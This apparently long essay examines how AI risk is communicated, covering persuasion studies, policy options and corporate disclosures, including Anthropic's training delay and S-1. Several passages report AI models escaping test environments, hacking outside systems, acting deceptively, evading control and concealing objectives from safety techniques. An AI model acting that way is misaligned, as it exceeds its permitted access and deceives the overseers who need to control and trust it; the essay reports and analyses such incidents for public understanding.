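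More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This doesn't prove making people angrier would produce more signatures, because people who already opposed AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

The same post contrasts about 300 people at a London march over extinction risk with more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes far less time than marching, so the comparison is poor evidence of which danger motivates people more. The randomized trial is much better evidence.

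### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent.

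The change was smaller than the 20-point jump in the median suggests. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61 percent of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for exact figures, and the median jumped because the middle answer moved from the range of 40 to 60 percent into the next one up.

People who already knew a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

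People who attend a talk with such a title have chosen to hear about the subject. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, although that question did not assume unimpeded development. About half of the 180 or so attendees are missing from the comparison, and some of the rest may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Without a group that heard a different talk, the survey can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of attending the event.

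### Replacing warnings with an incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The first-round script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

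In the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. An AI catastrophe, which had sounded like conjecture in the first round, now seemed plausible.

The firm gives no figures for the change. It also rewrote other parts of the script and ran the two rounds weeks apart, so the incident may not account for all of the change. But the result makes sense, because listeners have to trust an executive to accept the executive's warning, while an account of an incident gives them something to judge for themselves. The account can still mislead them if the writer overstates what the incident shows.

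People in the first round supported six safety measures, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to frighten people to win support for these measures. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

### How a message can raise concern and still come last

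These findings can all be true because the researchers measured different things. In an invented example, three groups of 1,000 people each read one text, the first group about gardening, the second about extinction and the third about jobs.

| | Gardening text | Extinction text | Jobs text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worry about extinction by AI, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| People who email a lawmaker about AI | 20 | 50 | 80 |

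The researchers then show both AI texts to a fourth group, and 80 percent find the text about jobs more compelling than the one about extinction. Yet the extinction text raised worry and produced two and a half times as many emails as the gardening text. The ranking doesn't measure this effect because it only compares the two AI texts with each other.

People can also believe in a danger without giving it priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026, 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). One explanation, from Witte's model, is that people push away a fear they can do nothing about. Others may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

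A poll taken after a warning can't show that the warning changed anyone's mind. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 16, 2026) appeared soon after several people in the industry issued warnings. It reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, but some of them probably held that view already, and others may have been reacting to news of AI incidents.

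### Persuaded readers and better-informed readers

These studies of catastrophic risk measured concern, support for a policy or willingness to act, but not whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. That omission matters most to people who think messages should inform. It should also matter to people who want to motivate the public, because their defense of fear appeals depends on the fear being proportionate to the danger.

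More concern can make a person's beliefs more or less accurate. A frightening article may bring someone who has never considered that AI might be dangerous closer to the evidence, but a reader who is already certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 has no good reason to become more worried. A researcher who reports only that average concern rose treats both readers' increased concern as a success.

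Greater confidence also doesn't show that a warning informed people accurately. The Harvard audience became surer of their estimates, which Kestin and Soares read as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive talk for a false conclusion would also make people surer. In Ward's experiment, the more persuasive versions focused on one person, while the others described the scale of the problem. Readers whose concern rose most may therefore have learned less about how common the harm was.

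The study that comes closest to measuring this gap looked at a present harm, bad health advice from chatbots. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans looked at a chatbot's answers to health questions. Some saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The rest first read cards that explained particular risks and gave examples. Those who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for the others.

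Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, which is what a patient needs to know. Readers who already understood AI well became more confident, while those who disliked analytical thinking became less so. But even this study measured how confident people felt and did not test whether they could tell sound medical advice from dangerous advice.

### An experiment that would measure accuracy

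Although nobody can check an estimate of extinction, researchers can test the beliefs on which people base it.

Researchers could randomly assign 3,200 adults to four groups of 800. One group would read about an unrelated subject. The second would read an alarming article about AI, the third a reassuring one, and the fourth a complete one that gives the range of expert opinion, the quality of the evidence and what would change the estimate of the risk. Several people would write versions of each article, so that the results would not depend on one writer's skill.

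Half the readers of each AI article would also get a paragraph about one response to the danger and how well it works. The researchers could then compare the two halves to see whether reading about a response makes people more willing to believe a threat is real.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is a partial precedent. Participants gave their views on loss of control and safety testing before and after reading briefing packets that differed in how human they made AI sound. An experiment on how accurate readers' beliefs are would also need questions with known answers.

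Participants could judge twenty claims right after reading and again a month later. Five claims would be true and alarming, five false and alarming, five true and reassuring, and five false and reassuring. A true alarming claim is that AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. A false alarming claim is that most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought extinction by AI more likely than not. A true reassuring claim is that Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm from the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026, and a false reassuring claim is that Anthropic noticed each break-in as it happened.

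Suppose people who read about the unrelated subject believe 50 percent of the true alarming claims and 30 percent of the false ones. If readers of the alarming article believe 75 percent of the true claims and 55 percent of the false ones, they have become more willing to believe alarming claims but no better at telling true from false, because the gap is still 20 points. If readers of the complete article believe 75 percent of the true claims but only 25 percent of the false ones, the gap is 50 points, so they have become better at telling true from false. Asking readers of the alarming and complete articles how worried they feel might show no difference between them.

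Participants would also forecast about thirty events due within six months, such as whether another company will report that its model broke into an outside system. For each forecast, the researchers would calculate

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. The list should contain good news as well as bad, or habitual optimists and pessimists could do well without learning anything.

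Finally, participants could choose to email a lawmaker for or against an AI bill, and the researchers would count the emails on each side. If the alarming article produced more emails but worse answers, campaigners would know what they were giving up by using it. If the complete article produced as many emails and equally good answers, they would have no reason to prefer the alarming one.

The experiment is practical. About 525 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Starting with 800 per group would leave enough people even if a third dropped out before the second test, and Social Change Lab's trial had more participants in total. Writing the claims would be harder, because campaigners and skeptics would have to agree on the correct answers in advance. Otherwise, critics could accuse the researchers of marking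 their own opinions as facts.

A reader could do well on this test and still be wrong about the chance of extinction, which nobody can check. But readers have little reason to trust an article on such questions if it leaves them worse at judging claims that anyone can check.

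## What a message may say about how society should respond

Frightening messages work better when they include advice, so anyone who warns about AI has a reason to recommend something. But understanding a danger doesn't make someone an expert on the remedy. A researcher who has spent ten years studying how AI models deceive their testers may know nothing about treaties, or about how a delay in AI development would harm hospital patients.

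### Why a risk estimate doesn't settle the policy

Suppose everyone agrees that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a government is considering three measures. Better protection against the theft of AI models would lower the chance to 9 percent and cost little. A five-year halt in one country would lower it to 6 percent but delay new medicines. A worldwide halt would lower it to 2 percent if every country complied. If some countries cheated, the least careful developers would take the lead and the chance would rise to 12 percent.

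If there is a 20 percent chance that every country complies, the expected risk under the worldwide halt is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%,

which is no better than doing nothing. If the chance of compliance is 50 percent, the expected risk falls to 7 percent. The case for the halt therefore depends on evidence about how governments behave, and a diplomat may know more about that than a computer scientist. The choice between the first two measures depends on how much people value the medicines, and on whether those who would miss them have any say.

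People can support the same policy for different reasons. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent may both want companies to protect their models from theft. A message such as "AI could kill everyone, so we must ban it" leaves out the steps between the risk and the policy. So does "extinction is very unlikely, so we need no new rules", since fraud or biased decisions might justify rules on their own.

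### Arguing for one option or laying out several

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes two ways for experts to take part in a decision. An issue advocate argues for one option and so narrows the choice. An honest broker of policy alternatives lays out the options and leaves the choice to the decision-makers. In Pielke's example, a visitor asks where to eat. An advocate names a restaurant, while an honest broker provides something like a guide to all the restaurants in town.

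Pielke considers both roles legitimate. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts push a policy while claiming only to report the science. An AI researcher who announces that "the science shows we need a pause" is doing this, because no experiment can show how many years of medical progress are worth giving up for safety. The researcher could say instead, "I think the risk is about 20 percent. I also want a pause, because I would accept slower medical progress to reduce that risk, though other people may not."

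An honest broker, who lays out policy options without recommending one, still influences the choice by deciding which options to list. For example, a list of voluntary standards, mandatory testing and a tax omits a ban and the option of leaving companies alone. A committee whose members disagree is less likely than a single expert to omit such options. Official scientific panels and parliamentary research services serve people with opposing views, so they should lay out the options. A campaign group can argue for one option, because readers know that it is campaigning.

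### When no reader can remove the danger

Most research on efficacy information concerns things people can do for themselves, such as stopping smoking. Critics of fear appeals about climate change object that such advice is hard to give when one person can't carry out the measures that would work. The same difficulty applies to warnings about AI.

A campaigner can get around this by recommending political action that many people take together, but readers then have to judge whether they can take part, whether anyone in power will respond, and whether the policy would work if adopted. Hart and Feldman (2016) tested encouraging and discouraging messages on each of these points in news articles about climate change. People who read the encouraging articles were more willing to take political action than those who read the others. The study measured intentions, so it can't show how many people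 would have acted.

By one estimate, ControlAI's British campaign took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails to directly win over each parliamentarian. That can help someone decide whether to write to a politician, but it is not evidence that the rules ControlAI wants would make AI safer.

ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to pair their warnings with specific policy proposals and to point out that regulation already works for food and nuclear technology. These precedents show that governments can control dangerous industries. They are weaker evidence for any particular AI rule, because food inspectors know which bacteria to look for, while AI testers often don't know what a dangerous model would do.

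The guide also tells supporters to say they want only "the same standards and burden of proof" as for other high-risk engineering. That phrase leaves out the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. ControlAI could answer that nobody may open a bridge without showing that it will stand, and that nobody can yet show the equivalent for superintelligence. Supporters should make that argument, and use the word "ban", at the start.

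### What an adequate recommendation contains

"We must regulate AI before it's too late" gives a reader almost nothing to judge. An adequate recommendation specifies:

- who should act
- what they should do
- which risk this would reduce, and by how much
- what it would cost, and who would pay
- how anyone would know whether it had worked
- which other responses people propose

The hardest part is usually saying how much a response would reduce a risk. A writer who doesn't know can still say which way the risk would move and why, for example, "I expect outside testing to lower the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, because testers have found weaknesses that companies missed, but I can't say by how much." The reduction should be measured against what would have happened without the response, so a law that requires companies to run tests they already run reduces no risk, even if the tests are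 sensible.

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a policy prevented, so a recommendation also needs a more immediate sign that the policy is working. The table applies the list to four responses that people now urge in public, and its last column gives possible signs for each.

| Response | Who would act | Main danger addressed | Who would bear the cost | Nearer sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
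| Ban or pause on superintelligence | Governments, probably by treaty | Loss of control to AI far more capable than people | AI companies, and people who would have benefited from more advanced AI | Inspectors can account for the chips that training requires |
| Slower development with outside checks | AI companies and their regulators | Models that improve faster than safeguards | AI companies, and people who would wait longer for the benefits | Evaluators' objections actually stop or change some models |
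| Societal resilience | Hospitals, utilities, regulators and other institutions | Harm from models already in wide use | Taxpayers and the institutions' customers | Services recover faster in drills and real attacks |
| Global framework within a year | UN member states | Gaps between national protections | Governments, and companies that would face new tests | States agree on a text, and companies change their practices because of it |

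### Stopping

People who want to stop AI development think that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that slowing down won't make up for that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 is not enough because the driver can't see the edge.

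Supporters of a pause differ about what should end it. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) are in much better shape. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Readers asked to support a pause need to know which conditions for ending it the writer has in mind.

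Readers also need to know how a ban would be enforced. *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes an AI-written summary of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The summary describes a treaty that would monitor computing power, outlaw research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, "neutralize" data centers that break the rules. Someone who thinks superintelligence would certainly be fatal may accept the risk of armed conflict over a data center. But a leaflet that calls for a worldwide ban without mentioning that risk leaves out something that could change a reader's mind.

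In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Evidence about how quickly alignment research is advancing would help readers choose between these positions more than another estimate of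 the overall risk would.

### Slowing down under outside supervision

Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI, and slow frontier development more generally. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build and supervise AI, so they need enough time to do both well.

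In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. The headline "1,386 AI insiders want a slowdown" would overstate what they signed, since some may want the option without wanting to use it yet.

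The usual objection to slowing American AI development is that China would catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't apply to advances that Chinese researchers make themselves.

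One of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to develop its successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

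In September Amodei wrote of the value of gaining "an extra year or two". The 126-day waiting period would provide between about a sixth and a third of that, which shows why an advocate should estimate how much time a measure would gain. It doesn't show that the whole plan would fail, because the waiting period is only one part of it.

A fair message about slowing down AI development also mentions the people who oppose a slowdown. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. Their companies have much to gain from that, but patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover also have a reason to want speed.

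### Making society more resilient

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think AI will change society, but they doubt that slowing its progress should be the main defense. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, one careful company cannot protect a hospital from an attacker who uses another company's model. They consider alignment only one of many defenses, and resilience the most neglected.

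They also expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly the technology improves. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions rather than ignore them or protect them from change. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

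Resilience is attractive under deep uncertainty because it helps whatever causes the harm. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary criminal attack or a flood. The hospital can test this with a drill, so readers wouldn't have to trust anyone's forecast.

But "resilience" is too vague to be a recommendation until someone says which institution should do what. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) narrow it to US critical infrastructure, where they find that AI use is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. Advocates should also say which dangers resilience would leave in place. Backup generators, for example, would do little against a superintelligence that people could no longer control. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that this outcome is less likely than many forecasters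 think, and they report that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research in their tests. Readers should judge that claim about risk separately from the case for generators.

### A global framework within a year

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford to do this themselves. Guterres argued that existing protections are fragmented and that power is moving from governments to a few companies and individuals. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that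 people trust aviation and medicine because governments held their makers to account.

The strongest reason for a global response is that harm from AI crosses borders while most countries have little influence over how companies build it. Guterres noted that 111 countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never taken part in any discussion of the subject. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, proposed more specifically that when a country buys access to an AI model, the terms of sale should let it cut off the model in an emergency. Her proposal identifies who would act and what they would do, and a government could test it by switching a model off.

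News reports described Guterres's request differently. allAfrica quoted him asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged them to develop it within a year. The strongest version was Euronews' headline, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Its readers might expect working safeguards by the end of 2027, but states could meet the deadline by agreeing on a document that no company has to obey yet.

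Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so others will have to lead the work. Anyone who repeats the call should name the governments expected to lead it and explain what would happen if the United States or China stayed out.

These responses can be combined. A country could slow its own companies, strengthen its hospitals and negotiate a treaty at the same time. But responses compete when they need the same money or political attention, and one can make another harder. For example, a race to build AI first would make a treaty harder to negotiate.

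### What a six-week delay achieves

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Many people would learn of the delay from a single sentence, such as "Anthropic delays its next AI model by six weeks over safety concerns."

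A reader told only of a six-week delay at Anthropic could reasonably believe that it would postpone dangerous AI by six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. Research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so much of the progress still happens. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also comes from a single group, which wants a much longer slowdown.

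The same reader might also think that something had gone wrong, or that customers would have to wait for a finished product. Anthropic denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly described the six weeks as a pause in releasing the latest model, even though the article appeared in a specialist publication. Anthropic had paused some releases until it could improve its filters against misuse, but that was a separate measure.

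The company's two main stated aims were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, rather than postponing dangerous capabilities, according to the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. If the extra six weeks prevented such a theft, the delay could be well worth it even though it postponed dangerous AI by only two days. The estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't include that benefit.

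Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison shows how much of its lead Anthropic may be giving up, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of how much safer the public will be. Even that sacrifice is hard to assess. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

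One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. Outsiders could resolve more of this dispute if Anthropic published the schedule it had before the decision, the weaknesses it then fixed, and the standard it will apply in January. The evaluators now working inside the company could check all three.

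A smaller-sounding measure in the same announcement may do more to slow progress. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The company calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 37 days for superintelligence. The 14-day wait has more effect than the longer delay because it repeats with each new model.

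A short news item could give readers what they need: "Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Other research continues. According to forecasters who favor a much longer slowdown, the delay will postpone dangerous AI by an estimated two or three days, not counting any benefit from the safety work. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January."

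## Who is speaking: interests, trust and legal duties

Only people inside Anthropic know whether the company had meant to delay that training run anyway. Much of what the public hears about AI raises the same problem, because the speaker has evidence that listeners can't see and often has money or a reputation at stake.

The standards for an adequate message are the same for every speaker, whether a professor or an advertiser. But readers have to take some claims on trust, so speakers who stand to gain from a claim should disclose their interest and give readers more information they can check.

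### What trust rests on

Renn and Levine divided trust in a source into judgments about whether it is competent, objective, fair, consistent and well-meaning. In a 1997 study of environmental risks, Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum found that trust depended on whether people thought a source knew the subject, spoke openly and cared about them. Sources gained the most trust when they contradicted their stereotypes. Companies gained it when they seemed to care, and citizens' groups when they seemed expert. Michael Siegrist and other psychologists have found that people also trust those who seem to share their values.

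These impressions can be wrong. Given the evidence, people may trust a fluent executive too much and a nervous engineer who has read the test results too little. Shared values are a poor reason to trust a speaker's factual claims, since someone who votes as the reader does can still be mistaken about what an AI model did in a test. They are a better reason to trust the speaker's recommendations, which depend partly on values.

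Trust is also easier to lose than to gain. When Slovic asked students how news stories about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. An AI company that has hidden one incident may therefore get less trust than it deserves when it reports the next one honestly.

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In a Pew survey from late 2024, 76 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. That question was about scientists in general, and many leading AI scientists work for AI companies, so the figure may overstate how much people trust AI scientists on AI. These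 surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's views.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation of AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. The people most likely to believe a company head's warning may therefore be the least willing to act on it. The survey can't show whether trust shaped these opinions or the reverse.

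### Warnings as advertising

Like Luccioni and LaCroix, Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks extinction warnings advertise AI's power, but he adds that they can also be true (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He points out that such an expensive technology needs a sales pitch. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He counts the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei as part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

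Serazio's own research complicates the argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to prefer friendlier messages than warnings when they pay for advertising. Warnings might still impress investors and officials, who care more than ordinary customers do about how powerful the technology will become.

A second charge is that developers ask for rules that suit them. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more. Karpf prefers the approach of Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade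 Commission, who says the agency could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

A rule that benefits a company can still be good. A carmaker that already fits seat belts gains from a law requiring them, but the law also saves lives. Karpf's objection is most useful as a reason to look for responses missing from a company's proposals, such as stricter liability.

Talk of "rogue" AI can also shift blame from a company to its product. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. If that is right, a headline about a rogue AI leaves out the company that let the attack happen.

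### How much a motive should matter

A motive to warn can make a warning weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company has found a serious danger in its newest model and kept the details secret. The company's chief executive then gives a speech about the dangers of AI. If chief executives give such speeches 80 percent of the time when there is a hidden danger and 60 percent of the time when there isn't, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 13 percent.

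Suppose a reader who puts the chance of a hidden danger at 10 percent has been following one particular engineer, who then resigns and gives up valuable shares. If engineers like this resign 10 percent of the time when there is a hidden danger and 1 percent of the time when there isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 53 percent.

But people usually hear about a resignation only after it happens. If a hundred engineers are in the same position and decide independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will resign even if there is no hidden danger. News that somebody has resigned should therefore raise the estimated probability of danger only to about 15 percent. Ten resignations out of a hundred would be much stronger evidence.

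When someone makes a personal sacrifice to issue a warning, such as giving up pay, that is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Journalists who interview someone who has resigned should ask what that person saw, and whether a colleague who stayed saw the same thing and judged it differently.

Insiders deserve attention despite their interests because they often have evidence that nobody else has. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that independent skeptics could not have worked out from outside.

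The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If a company had a 95 percent chance of calling its model safe whatever its tests showed, readers would learn nothing from the statement and should keep their estimate at 10 percent. Chip makers and investors gain when the public feels calm about AI, and so do AI companies when they describe their own safeguards. A professor who has spent years calling AI overrated has a reputation to protect. Campaigners may gain donations and book sales from alarm.

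Developers often say both that AI is dangerous and that their own company is handling it carefully. The second claim deserves closer scrutiny because it is more likely to win customers and fend off regulators.

### Signs of sincerity

People tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded students more when he called for tougher courts than when he called for weaker ones. A developer that warns about AI can benefit from the same effect, because the warning seems to go against the company's interests even if it does the company no harm. Readers therefore need to look at the company's actions as well as its statements.

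| What to look at | More likely if the warning is sincere | More likely if it is mainly strategic |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy | Includes rules that would cost the speaker something | Mostly requires what the speaker already does |
| The company's own products | Names specific faults | Stresses how powerful they are |
| Different audiences | Investors and customers hear what lawmakers hear | The warning changes with the audience |
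| Conduct | The speaker gives up money or time | Business continues as before |
| New evidence | The warning softens when tests go well | The warning stays the same whatever the tests show |

Anthropic shows some signs of each. It has disclosed specific faults in its models, repeated its warning to investors, and delayed a training run, at an uncertain cost. But it sold shares to the public while describing a danger to humanity. Karpf's view that its leader is sincere but commercially ambitious fits this record better than the theory that the warnings are only marketing.

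People within a company also have different motives. A researcher may write a warning out of fear, and a manager may approve it because it will impress investors.

Speakers who reassure the public can also show that they are sincere. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible should have little objection to accepting full liability for one, because the expected cost would be almost zero. Executives who call the danger imaginary while lobbying against liability should explain why they need the protection. If they fear expensive lawsuits over harms they didn't cause, they should say so.

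### Company reports and outside evaluators

Disclosure can reduce the need for trust. California law now requires the largest AI developers to publish a report with each new model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The company still chooses most of the tests. It may also remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

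These reports help most when they contain statements that later events could contradict. Readers could not detect whether a statement like "We take safety seriously" was false. When Anthropic reported that its first search for break-ins had missed a set of tests, it gave outsiders a specific claim to check and a reason to think it would publish unwelcome findings.

Outside evaluators can check what a company leaves out. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI brought in METR after the Hugging Face incident, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

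Karpf doubts that placing evaluators inside AI companies, as Anthropic has done, will work without legal backing. Bank supervisors can work in a bank's offices and remain independent because the government requires banks to admit them. An evaluator at an AI company may share an office with people who earn several times as much, and may hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

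These are good reasons to want stronger evaluators, but METR's findings still have some value. A weak evaluator can uncover a fault, and its criticism of a company is more believable than its praise because criticism puts its access at risk. A report should say who paid the evaluators, what they could examine, whether the company could change the text, and what would happen if they objected to a release.

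### A prospectus that mentions extinction

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Before Anthropic filed, people wondered whether its lawyers would let it repeat its public warnings there. The State of AI, a commentary site, expected the lawyers to recast catastrophe as legal liability and damage to the company's reputation. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* joked that the company would say it could not guarantee that its products wouldn't bring about the collapse of civilization.

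Anthropic's real S-1, published on October 26, 2026, was close to the joke. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, and that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these some of the most extreme risk factors ever to appear in such a filing.

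Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful in one than in a speech. But the same law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to complain later. Mentioning extinction in its prospectus does Anthropic little harm and may protect it in court, so the mention doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

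Other parts of the filing are more informative because they are less flattering. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic promotes itself on safety, so it has no obvious marketing reason to admit this. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

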